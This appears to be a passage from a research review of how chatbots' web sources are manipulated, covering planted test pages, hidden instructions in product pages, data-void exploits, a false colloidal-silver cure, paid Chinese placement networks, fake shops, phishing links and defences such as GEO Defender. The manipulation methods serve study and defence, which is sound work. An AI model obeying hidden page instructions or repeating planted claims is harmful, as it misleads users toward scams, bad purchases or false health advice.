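The participants were psychology undergraduates, and the model had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could. An ordinary chatbot that repeats a paid article might be less convincing. But it would also be right much of the time on other subjects, so its errors would be harder to notice than if it were always wrong.

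### Whether users leave

People can change how they search within months, even after years of habit. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 households and compared those that adopted ChatGPT with those that adopted it later. After a brief rise, adopters' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo fell by about 39% of their earlier average within 20 to 30 weeks. This gives some support to the expectation that competition will discipline developers.

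The records do not show why households changed or link the change to the quality of sources. Many households also kept using both services. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to people without accounts in February 2025, existing users without accounts used ChatGPT more, with no detectable overall change in their conventional searches. Only those who had made fewer conventional searches to begin with cut back, by 3.71 searches a week, or about 36%. If dissatisfied users leave as gradually, a developer may struggle to link the loss to a particular kind of bad answer.

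Users sometimes reward better information. Miroyan and colleagues compared a Gemini model with and without web search, hiding the citations so they could not sway the vote. Users preferred the version with search for factual questions, though not overall. Models that reasoned before answering also did best in the main comparison. They filtered out irrelevant pages and cited fewer sources than similar models that did not reason. This supports the LessWrong commenter's usefulness argument, although these models may have won votes for other reasons.

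It is harder to judge from these results whether customers will pay for reliable sources, because the $1 offer put a price on the book rather than on honest advice. Qiu and Mei argue that developers need to understand and control the commercial influence in their answers to keep the trust that retains their users, but this is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of lost customers. Perplexity's retreat from advertising suggests that at least one company believed trust affected its business.

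Neither of the main experiments could settle whether users notice and penalise bad sources. Salvi and colleagues observed a single shopping session for an inexpensive book, and they note that repeated use could either strengthen a chatbot's influence or make people more sceptical. The students studied by Jones and colleagues had five conversations, but each lasted only about a minute in the first experiment, and the students could not switch to a rival adviser or cancel a subscription.

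A developer could test whether users penalise bad sources by giving a random half of its users stronger source defences for a year and comparing how many stayed in each group. If equal numbers stayed, the defences would have gained the developer no customers, though they might still have protected people from bad purchases. Google's three-month experiment with worse search results came closest to this, but it tested a general decline in quality, which users can notice more easily than a paid ranking. Li and Aral point out that only search engine companies can run such experiments on real users, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results.

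## Tests of how well chatbots resist manipulation, and what defences cost

When a chatbot repeats claims from a manipulated page, its developer may have been unable to filter the page out or had too little reason to try. Researchers cannot observe a company's reasons, but they can publish test pages and see which chatbots repeat the claims in them. If some chatbots filter out content that others repeat, or if a small research team can build a filter that works, it is less likely that developers with poor defences were unable to do better.

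### Early tests

In 2024, Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what evidence influences language models. According to the Guardian's summary, quoted in Price's *The Chatbot Optimisation Game*, models relied too much on superficial relevance, such as the right technical terms, and ignored signs people use to judge whether a page is trustworthy, such as scientific references and neutral language.

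Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, made web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Copilot recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time, and 59.4% of the time when its page contained hidden instructions, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras. When several sellers manipulated Copilot at once, all of them lost recommendations, much as in Hu's prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections, so at least one developer could do more about hidden instructions once outsiders had pointed them out.

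The researchers' questions told Copilot to look at their website, but a real manipulator must first get the chatbot to retrieve a page. Wen and colleagues compared five such academic studies and found that all assumed the manipulated text had already reached the model. Only Nestaas and colleagues used chatbots on the live web. In 2026, two research teams tested the whole process by publishing pages and waiting for chatbots to find them.

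### Invented subjects on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a real debate about technology. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures to look for in chatbots' answers. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on nine public platforms that chatbots often cite, then questioned ten chatbots every day for a week.

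Eight of the ten chatbots cited an article about the made-up concept, including all four English-language chatbots tested (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). Only three cited an article about the product, and only three cited one about the debate. The table covers the made-up concept and counts each chatbot's answers from the day it first cited an article.

| Chatbot | Cited a test article | Repeated a planted phrase or figure |
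|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |

Each row covers only 20 to 35 answers. The eighth chatbot, Yuanbao, cited the articles in all five of its remaining answers but repeated nothing distinctive from them. Qwen and DeepSeek never cited the articles.

Citations are a poor measure of influence, since Perplexity linked to the test articles in more than a third of its answers without repeating any of the planted details. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a test article and 7.5% repeated something distinctive from one.

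Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and products. Nine reached at least one chatbot, and seven reached five or more. In this repeat, 32.4% of answers cited a test article and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. This suggests that the made-up concept was not just a lucky choice, despite the results for the product and the debate. Many other pages already discussed the debate, and these probably reduced the influence of the researchers' articles.

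In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, which are subjects with little or no content on the web. They based these on harmless inventions, such as a claim that small aircraft are always red, and published only one page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% drew on the page or listed it as a source.

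| Where the page stood | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pages | 33% | 30% | 30% |

The website a page appeared on made far more difference than how the page was written. Guerra and colleagues put statistics, citations and an early summary on most of their pages but not the others, and detected no effect. Liu and colleagues also found that the platform mattered. In one of their comparisons, chatbots cited none of 40 articles on a self-hosted blog within a week, but did cite a single matching article on a platform they already favoured.

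Developers already keep out some of the cheapest manipulation by choosing which websites to trust, but this works less well against an agency that publishes on trusted platforms.

Both teams, like the BBC journalist with the hot-dog article, mostly used subjects that no other web pages covered. A liver-tablet maker's pages compete with those of hospitals, regulators and rival brands, so these success rates are probably too high for common health questions. They are a better guide for a new brand that has written nearly all the web pages about itself.

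### Warnings in the answer

A chatbot cannot check a claim that appears on only one page, but it can tell the user that it found the claim nowhere else. Guerra and colleagues found warnings or hedges in 26.8% of the 149 answers that used content from their pages. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones.

The chatbots expressed doubt about these pages more often when the user had done so first, which is fairly good evidence that the missing warnings are not due to inability alone. A developer could instruct its model to be wary whenever the sources are few and unfamiliar, whatever the user's tone. This would need hardly any extra computing.

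The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also asked about honest pages. A sceptical question may make a model hedge about everything, which would add doubt to good answers as well as bad ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid showing doubt, since Li and Aral found that people trusted an answer less when it marked its own weak passages.

Chatbots can also keep citing articles after they are deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the made-up concept four days later. A publishing platform that removes a paid ranking therefore cannot count on chatbots to stop using it immediately.

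### A false medical claim

The live tests used claims that nothing on the web contradicted, but Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI systems, tested one that contradicts medical knowledge. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes how the company's researchers built a plausible website of gluten-free recipes and added the false claim that colloidal silver, a suspension of silver particles, could heal coeliac disease. They tried 24 ways of making the claim more persuasive, in 5,525 runs across five models.

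Fake editorial articles that repeated the claim worked best. Llama-4-Maverick promoted the false cure in 92% of runs with these articles, and in 98% when the researchers added a listicle. GPT-4o-mini promoted it in 84% of runs with both. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted, and Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted consistently.

Lasso stands to benefit from alarming figures, and the highest ones come from older models: GPT-4o-mini (2024), Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 (both from the first half of 2025). The low figures are more informative because they show that a model can resist this kind of manipulation. Two models rejected material that fooled others.

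It is harder to say why they resisted. General ability is one possible reason, but size alone cannot explain it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Another is that developers train models to be careful about medical advice, for reasons unrelated to manipulated websites. Anthropic and xAI, which develops Grok, may also have trained their models specifically to distrust the pages they retrieve. Lasso could have learned more by also testing an equally false claim about a non-medical subject, such as office chairs. If a model resisted only the medical claim, caution about health would probably be the reason.

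Grok's results in the two tests suggest that it is not generally good at spotting manipulated pages. It rejected the silver cure but cited articles about the made-up concept in 94% of its later answers. The tests may have used different versions of Grok, but they also used different kinds of claim. A model can check a supposed cure for coeliac disease against what it learned about the disease in training, but it has learned nothing about a newly invented concept.

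Other chatbots were just as inconsistent. Qwen ignored the made-up concept, but after it first cited an article about the made-up product, it cited one in 57% of its answers. Guerra and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the three chatbots they tested, although their test could have missed small differences. But Gemini was much more likely than ChatGPT to use a page on an established website, and much less likely to use one on a new website.

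Some chatbots may also appear resistant because they search less or use a smaller index. DeepSeek cited none of the articles in the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, and an outsider cannot tell whether it rejected them or never found them. A chatbot that never finds a manipulated page may also miss useful new pages, such as a recent safety warning about a brand of liver tablets. Forethought proposes publishing rankings of chatbots by how well they resist manipulation, but a single ranking would not distinguish chatbots that reject manipulated pages from those that never find them.

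### How GEO Defender works

Li and colleagues combined their two defences, one for selecting pages and one for writing the answer, into a system called GEO Defender. It targets a subtler kind of manipulation than a false cure. Someone rewrites one of ten candidate pages so that chatbots will cite it, but keeps its facts the same.

A small language model first reads the question with each page and judges whether the page meets the user's need. The page's score is how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". Li and colleagues left this model unchanged and trained a small add-on to adjust its scores. Each training example contained an original page, a rewritten copy of it and another honest page on the same question. The add-on learned to score both honest pages above the copy.

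To measure each adjustment, the researchers convert the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the ten pages. The adjustment to a page is then

r = log(share after adjustment / share before adjustment)

If a page's share falls from 20% to 5%, r is the natural logarithm of 0.25, or about −1.4. Training pushes r for the rewritten copy below r for each honest page and penalises any difference in r between the two honest pages. Without this penalty, the add-on could succeed by promoting one honest page far above the other, which would distort the ranking.

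The chatbot's main model receives the five pages with the highest adjusted scores, along with a set of written rules. Each rule describes signs of manipulation, signs that a suspicious page is sound, and when the rule applies. The advice in a rule can be to use a page normally, keep it only as a fallback, or ignore it.

A language model drafted these rules by comparing successful answers with failures. An answer failed if it used the rewritten page or neglected good evidence from honest pages. After each batch of examples, the model could add, refine, merge or remove rules. The system needed only 36 training examples, based on 12 questions, and required no change to the chatbot's main model.

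### What it removes and what it costs

Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender on 616 cases. To make them, they took a page for each of 88 questions and rewrote it with seven methods, four of which were absent from the training examples. The last column of the table compares the number of citations of honest pages with the number in answers written before any page was rewritten.

| Model | Cited the rewritten page, no defence | Cited it with GEO Defender | Citations of honest pages with GEO Defender |
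|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 5.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9% | 5.5% | 105.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.4% | 5.2% | 87.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.1% | 7.8% | 103.8% |
| Average | 50.3% | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The manipulation was less powerful than the 50.3% average suggests. Five of the ten pages reach the main model, so a random page would get there half the time without any rewriting. The ordinary ranking program let the rewritten page through in 56% of cases, and the models then cited about nine in ten of those pages. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models cited the same pages before the rewriting, so much of the 50.3% may not be due to the manipulation.

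By the same reasoning, a fall to 6.2% probably does much more than cancel the benefit of the rewriting. It is closer to a penalty, which might deter agencies but would be harsh on an honest publisher who had added statistics and a clearer summary to a good page. Xu and colleagues designed their reward for verifiable facts to avoid penalizing such publishers. The GEO Defender tests included no honestly optimized pages, so its false-positive rate on them is unknown.

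The defended answers were, on average, about as good as answers written from the original pages. GPT-5.5 compared each pair on a scale from −2 (the defended answer was much worse) to 2 (much better), and the average was −0.01. About a quarter of the defended answers were worse, a quarter were better and the rest were comparable. GPT-5.5's own defended answers were slightly worse on average, at −0.12, which was the only difference too large to put down to chance.

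Li and colleagues don't report how much delay the add-on causes, but it should be short because the add-on works inside a ranking step that the chatbot needs anyway, and the main model still writes its answer in a single pass. The rules make every prompt longer, a small expense that would add up for a company with a billion users.

A developer could also use only the adjusted ranking, without the rules. On GPT-5.5, this cut citations of the rewritten page from 45.5% to 10.1%, while citations of honest pages stayed at 98.8%. Adding the rules halved the remaining manipulation but reduced citations of honest pages to 86.7%. A developer worried mostly about false positives would probably choose the ranking alone.

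Simpler defences did badly. A general instruction to watch for manipulative pages lowered the average only from 50.3% to 47.0%. A filter for unnatural text flagged honest pages more often (4.5%) than rewritten ones (2.4%). A company that had tried only these methods might honestly conclude that the problem was too hard to solve.

But GEO Defender is inexpensive to copy. Li and colleagues have published its code, and rules drafted for one model also worked on the others, with rates between 4.1% and 9.1%. A large developer could build a comparable defence against this particular kind of rewriting if it wanted to.

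It is unclear whether such a defence would last. The rewriting methods in the test were not adapted to get around it, whereas the simulated publisher in Xu and colleagues' research overcame most of the effect of warnings within a few rounds. Each test case also had nine honest pages and only one rewritten page. An agency with many coordinated accounts could fill several of the ten places, and a program that assesses each page separately might not detect the coordination.

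### Whether better models solve the problem

The GEO Defender tests offer little support for the LessWrong commenter's expectation that capable models would recognise spam without special defences. Among the undefended models, GPT-5.5 cited the rewritten page least often, but only by about four percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 cited it slightly more often than any of the three open-weight models, which anyone can download.

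This is not quite a fair test of the commenter's argument, because the rewritten pages were as accurate as the originals. A model that judged pages only on accuracy would have no grounds to reject them, and its answer might not mislead users. Lasso's false cure is a fairer test, and its results fit the commenter's prediction better. Among the models with known release dates, the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted the false cure, and the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, was badly fooled. But five models from five developers are too few to establish a trend.

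Greater ability helps less on subjects that a model has no information about. Even a very capable model cannot determine from one page whether a new brand of liver tablets is any good. It would need outside evidence, such as whether the page's author usually writes about something else. A model would also need outside evidence to detect that somebody had secretly paid for an accurate article. None of these tests covered such articles.

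Liu and colleagues paid a GEO agency $14 to promote an invented research method, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 articles. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited one of them and repeated its made-up details within an hour of the agency delivering the last article. Anyone could see from the posting accounts' histories that they had previously written about unrelated businesses. Liu and colleagues suggest checking for such abrupt changes of subject, near-copies and posts that appear almost simultaneously, but they have not tested how many honest authors these checks would flag.

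Most chatbot developers can see only the public part of an account's history. Some Chinese developers can see more, because they belong to companies that also run publishing platforms. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from sites that ByteDance owns or is closely tied to, and Baidu's chatbot Wenxin took 24.4% from sites with the same ties to Baidu. Both shares were more than 13 times the share that other chatbots took from the same sites. These companies can inspect the accounts behind many of the articles they cite, so lack of information is a weaker excuse for them. They may also have less reason to be strict, because citing their own sites can bring those sites visitors.

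Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all ten chatbots. The developers of ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi replied that they would take the findings into account in future improvements. If someone repeats the experiment in a year and the same kinds of article still get through, it will not be because these developers were unaware of the problem.

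## Measurements of manipulated sources in chatbots now in use

Researchers can show that a manipulated page can reach a chatbot's answer by planting test pages. To learn how often real companies' manipulated pages do this, they have to look at what chatbots cite when people ask ordinary questions. Several teams took this approach in 2026 to study paid rankings, fake shops and phishing pages.

The results are easy to misread because a study can measure exposure, influence or harm. Exposure means a chatbot retrieves or cites a manipulated page. Influence means the page changes the answer, for example by adding a brand of liver tablets the chatbot would otherwise have omitted. Harm means a user loses money, health or something else of value. Exposure doesn't always lead to influence, or influence to harm, because a chatbot can cite a paid ranking without following it and a user can ignore bad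 advice. Most studies measure exposure, since anyone can collect a chatbot's citations.

### Two purchased articles

The most detailed study is by Tang and colleagues, who are university researchers. They paid a GEO agency to publish two articles promoting a company that did not exist. The articles identified two accounts that certainly published for money, one on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and one on the news platform 360kuai. The researchers inferred everything else about the network from these two accounts.

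A paid article has to name its client somewhere, so the researchers followed the names. A language model picked out likely client names from the titles of the two accounts' other articles. The researchers discarded names that ordinary writers often use, then searched the platforms for the rest and examined every account that had one in a title. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs:

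- it wrote about two or more clients;
- it shared a title, or a near-copy of one, with another account writing about the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

Each accepted account supplied more names, which led to more accounts. The researchers also used names from Bilibili to start a search of Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by Baidu. They ended with 3,755 accounts. They collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 to analyse. These accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as placements.

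That total is uncertain, partly because only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified about half by typical wording in the title, and most of the others with a program trained on a language model's judgements. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the labels 89% of the time, but the agreement score the researchers report implies about 77% agreement by chance alone. On the other hand, the search probably missed many accounts. The researchers estimate that it found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts it could have reached.

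The test of the rule for accepting accounts was also weak. In a sample of 72, the rule accepted 60 of the 65 accounts that a human checker assigned to the network, and 5 of the 7 that the checker considered ordinary. This means 92.3% of the accepted accounts were correct, compared with 90.3% if the rule had accepted all 72. The sample suggests that most of the accounts do belong to the network, but it provides little evidence about whether the rule can recognise an ordinary account.

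### Articles with hardly any readers

The typical network account on Bilibili has nine followers, and 68% of the main Bilibili accounts published a placement as their first article. The clients are therefore probably paying for a place in search results or chatbots' answers.

As Chinese chatbots began to search the web, listicles rose from 16% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Most of the increase came from new accounts, while older ones mostly continued as before.

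Excluding nationally known brands, 96% of placements promoted legal, everyday goods and services, including health products (17%) and financial services (14%). Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mainly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. Placements for everyday products are harder to filter out, because a chatbot developer cannot block every page about bicycles or face masks the way it can block casinos.

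### How often chatbots cite the network

Tang and colleagues then asked nine chatbots ten questions of the kind the articles were written to answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. Nine questions were about product or service categories, and the tenth was about which GEO agency is good. They usually asked each question three times, and collected 254 answers in October 2026.

They traced the pages cited for the nine category questions at three levels. The strict level counts only pages by a known network account. The extended level adds apparent copies on other websites. The broad level adds every page that names the client, including honest reviews and news reports.

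| Chatbot | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All distinct pages | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The overall strict figure of 4.5% represents about 71 of 1,580 pages, and one company's chatbot, Wenxin, cited roughly 60 of those 71. The strict share for the other eight chatbots together is about 1%. Most of those eight reached the network through copies on news portals and other sites, if at all.

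Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a platform that Baidu also runs. Of the network accounts that had written about the clients in question, chatbots cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Baidu therefore had the most exposure and also the best means of reducing it. This could mean that Baidu has little motive to act, or that agencies put their best efforts into the platform its chatbot reads.

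The shares apply only to questions that the network was trying to influence, so they do not mean that one in twenty of all the pages chatbots cite is a paid placement. The researchers ran the tests in Chinese from the United States. The ChatGPT and Gemini rows are a poor guide to the current products because the researchers reached both through programming interfaces with older models, including GPT-4o.

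### Whether the articles change the answers

To look for influence, Tang and colleagues chose 14 more clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight chatbots one question about each client's category. The answers named the client in 52% of 334 cases and a leading brand that did not use the network in 68%.

The comparison does not show how much paying an agency helps a minor brand, because it does not measure how often chatbots would have named these clients without the articles. Chatbots named the clients 52% of the time, so the articles added seven percentage points if the rate without them would have been 45%, and 47 points if it would have been 5%. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with similar brands that bought no articles, or with the same brands before they bought any.

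Even the gap between 52% and 68% may be due to chance. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so 334 answers to 14 questions contain less information than 334 independent ones. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the true difference could be anywhere from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 points in the clients'.

In the first set of tests, 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning the client also mentioned the client, compared with 15% of other answers. This result has the same problem. The cited page may have led the model to mention the client, or the client may be popular enough that many pages mention it and the model could have named it without them.

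Clients that bought more articles did not appear in more answers. Chatbots named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, such as exam preparation, and in at most 17% of answers in four others, such as cat food. The number of articles did not explain the difference between categories, and a separate test with 40 other clients also found no relationship.

This does not show that placements are ineffective, because all of these clients had bought some articles, and the first few may have an effect while the rest add nothing. Brands that chatbots leave out may also buy more articles for that reason, which would hide a real effect. If a few articles are enough, a developer that filtered out 90% of placements might barely change its chatbot's answers, because the remaining 10% could still supply the brand's name.

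One case comes closer to showing influence. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 placements for a bicycle brand. Many of the placements described a traditional hierarchy of makers, "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Gemini repeated it from a network article. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. The answers clearly overlap with the source text, but an article outside the known network also contained the hierarchy, and nobody knows which page came first.

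At least one chatbot recognised the promotion and told the user about it, as a good defence against manipulated sources would. But this is a single answer, and the chatbot may have drawn on something already written about the campaign.

Chatbots also did fairly well when there was an official record to find. The researchers asked whether two clients, a stock-advice firm and a face-mask brand, were reliable. In 18% of the 50 answers, the chatbot cited a network article defending the client. Yet 19 of the 25 answers about the stock-advice firm mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. This result covers only one firm, but it suggests that paid praise does not easily hide a documented offence. Chatbots are unlikely to find such a record for a product that is merely ineffective, such as a brand of liver tablets that does nothing.

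No such record existed for the question about GEO agencies. Of the 25 answers, 21 recommended at least one agency that advertised through the network, and one agency appeared in 17. Hardly anyone except the agencies themselves has a reason to write about them.

### Titles that change and accounts that stay

The network of accounts wrote fewer ranked lists after Chinese television exposed the trade in March 2026, using such lists as its example. Among the main Bilibili accounts' placements, the share with titles that announced a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles that asked a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

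The bicycle campaign relied mainly on rankings for longer, then changed within days. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were rankings. In early September, at about the time of a regulator's bulletin on malicious GEO, 71 of 80 took other forms. Many were written as corrections, warning that rankings or AI answers were misleading before giving the brand's "real" position. A chatbot that checked its sources for scepticism might have rated these pages as more trustworthy.

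Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the agencies were avoiding detection or their clients had started ordering something different. Either way, a filter trained on ranking titles would have caught half of these placements in December and less than a fifth by September.

The publishing pattern persisted after the titles changed. Of the 27 accounts that posted the bicycle brand's new articles, 16 had posted its rankings in August. For the typical client on Bilibili, another account also posted about that client in 61.5% of an account's active weeks, compared with 29.4% expected from random timing. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly shared titles, with the second copy typically appearing 32 minutes after the first. The researchers use these patterns to argue for judging linked accounts instead of single pages. An agency can reword a title in seconds, but publishing for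 many clients through many accounts leaves evidence that can't be seen in any single article.

Judging accounts could also be efficient. Just 116 of the 1,985 accounts, almost all on Baijiahao, had published 27.5% of the placements, and Baidu could investigate that many by hand.

However, the rule matched most of the few ordinary accounts in its test, as well as 51 real news outlets that carried sponsored articles, so a developer that used it as a filter could demote many honest writers. More than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had stopped posting placements by the last two months of the study, and their replacements would start with no history. Agencies that learned of the rule could also spread their posts over several weeks. That delay would be costly because clients want results soon, and Hu's model suggests that raising the cost of each attempt is worthwhile even when it does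 not stop every one.

### Fake shops

Scam shops are a more obvious danger than paid rankings. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. Podqi has a commercial interest in showing that brands need protection. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of the test in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (roughly, "ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake stores").

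Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. It counted a website as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits, or was an abandoned address that a scammer could take over. Overall, about 9% of answers included a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

These figures measure exposure, so they include answers that mentioned a risky site only to warn against it. According to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended shopping there, 34% showed the site without comment and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

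ChatGPT was much better at warning people, doing so in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, the other two can have warned shoppers in only about 3% of such cases. ChatGPT's rate shows that warnings are possible. A developer whose chatbot gives almost none could improve without detecting more scams, because in some cases the chatbot may already have signs that something is wrong.

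Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky addresses 16% of the time. In one answer Antipov describes, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Chatbots sometimes invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Because these inventions are model errors rather than source manipulation, the 9% overstates how often scammers influenced an answer. An invented address can still become dangerous if a scammer later registers it.

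Podqi's ranking of the three chatbots is hard to interpret without knowing how many links each one gave. If every link had a 1% chance of being risky, an answer with 5 links would contain at least one risky link about 5% of the time, and an answer with 15 links about 14% of the time, even if both chatbots filtered their sources equally well. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how many links each chatbot gives.

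If Perplexity does filter less well, its result counts against the argument that subscriptions encourage better defences, because Google, which depends on advertising, did best. The difference is more likely to reflect ability, since Google has far more experience of fighting spam.

Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. The chatbots may have improved, or some of the shops may have closed, as scam shops often do. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

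### Phishing pages

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a June 2026 test in which the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. The questions resembled those customers ask, such as how to reach an account online.

The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers, or about 49, and 0.28% of all links were malicious. Perplexity again did worst. In one answer from Copilot, the first link led to an imitation of the Wells Fargo login page. In another case, when asked for the official website of the Kohl's department stores, a chatbot recommended a fake one.

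A year earlier, Netcraft had found that 34% of the websites in chatbots' answers did not belong to the brand in question. That figure is not directly comparable with the new figure of 1.7%. The earlier test used chatbots that did not search the web, and most of the wrong addresses were unclaimed or inactive. The new figure counts only working pages controlled by criminals that the chatbots had retrieved from the web.

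Netcraft, which would benefit from providing the service, advises companies to look for such pages and have them taken down. It attributes the results to GEO by scammers, which is plausible, though a phishing page can appear in an answer without having been optimized for chatbots. The company also cites research from Fudan University in which AI search engines stopped 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, while techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. This at least shows that scammers could gain from GEO.

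Netcraft's figure of 0.28% of links is far below the 4.5% of cited pages that Tang's group traced to paid rankings. The gap fits the theory that companies defend where failures are visible, since people notice an emptied bank account, but the two studies are too different to confirm it. Netcraft asked about some of the most famous brands, whose correct pages are easy to find, while Tang's group deliberately asked questions that paid articles were targeting. A fair test would ask the same chatbots both kinds of question about equally well-known companies.

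### From a bad link to a loss

Podqi and Netcraft asked the questions themselves, so neither measured how many real customers would click on the links or lose money. The low click rates in studies of ordinary AI answers are a poor guide to how often people would click on these links. Someone who asks for a login page or a shop wants a link, and is much more likely to use it than someone who asks about inflation.

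The evidence of harm consists of individual cases. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers copied the website of Russell & Bromley after the British shoe retailer stopped trading independently, and that ChatGPT's shopping results led to fake stores. According to the article, this exposed some users to fraud and theft of their payment details. Landymore credits the discovery to Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, which has its own reason to publicise scams. TechRadar reports a Microsoft warning that attackers had found ways to make AI tools recommend malicious downloads.

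These cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is. Banks and card companies could find out by asking fraud victims how they reached the fake site. A developer could also check its records for users who opened links later found to be malicious. It has little commercial reason to publish the results, although its insurers and large customers might want to see them.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

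A manipulator can reach chatbots through a forum they already read, without its own website or an agency with thousands of accounts. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, June 2026) reported on a Reddit community about biohacking, whose members discuss supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been posting there covertly so that chatbots would pick up the posts. Some peptides are sold on the grey market, so a bad recommendation could do more harm than it would for a product such as a bicycle.

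The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. The ban shows that they thought the problem was serious, but it does not measure exposure, influence or harm. Nobody counted how many of the posts came from companies or checked whether any chatbot repeated them. The moderators also blamed a general surge of interest in peptides and a large number of AI-written posts, so some of the posts they removed may have come from enthusiasts.

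In this case, developers left the defence to others, so volunteers had to police the forum. Their measures also affected members with honest questions about peptides, who lost a place to ask them. Neither burden fell on the companies whose chatbots made the forum worth manipulating.

A developer can also react by relying less on a forum. Notes for The GEO Show, a marketing podcast, report the share of citations that went to Reddit in two 14-day periods. ChatGPT's share dropped from 37.9% to 3.4%, while Perplexity's fell from 50% to 44.7% and Gemini's rose slightly. The podcast serves people who sell GEO, and its figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, one developer changed its sources drastically in a short time and two others did not, which would mean that heavy reliance on Reddit was a choice. The reason for the change could have been manipulation, cost, a licensing dispute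 or something else.

### Poor sources without a manipulator

A chatbot may cite a poor page because of manipulation, because its ranking program relies on the wrong signals, or because there is nothing better to cite. Knowing what chatbots cite in general helps to separate these causes.

Three academic audits from 2026 examine the sources behind AI search answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, examines how credible the websites Google cites are, how much they overlap with ordinary search results, and whether the answers are faithful to those websites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, by Li, Guan and colleagues, compares which websites appear across search engines and languages. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, by Zhen, Liu and colleagues, studies how the sources relate to the brands and other names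 in the answers.

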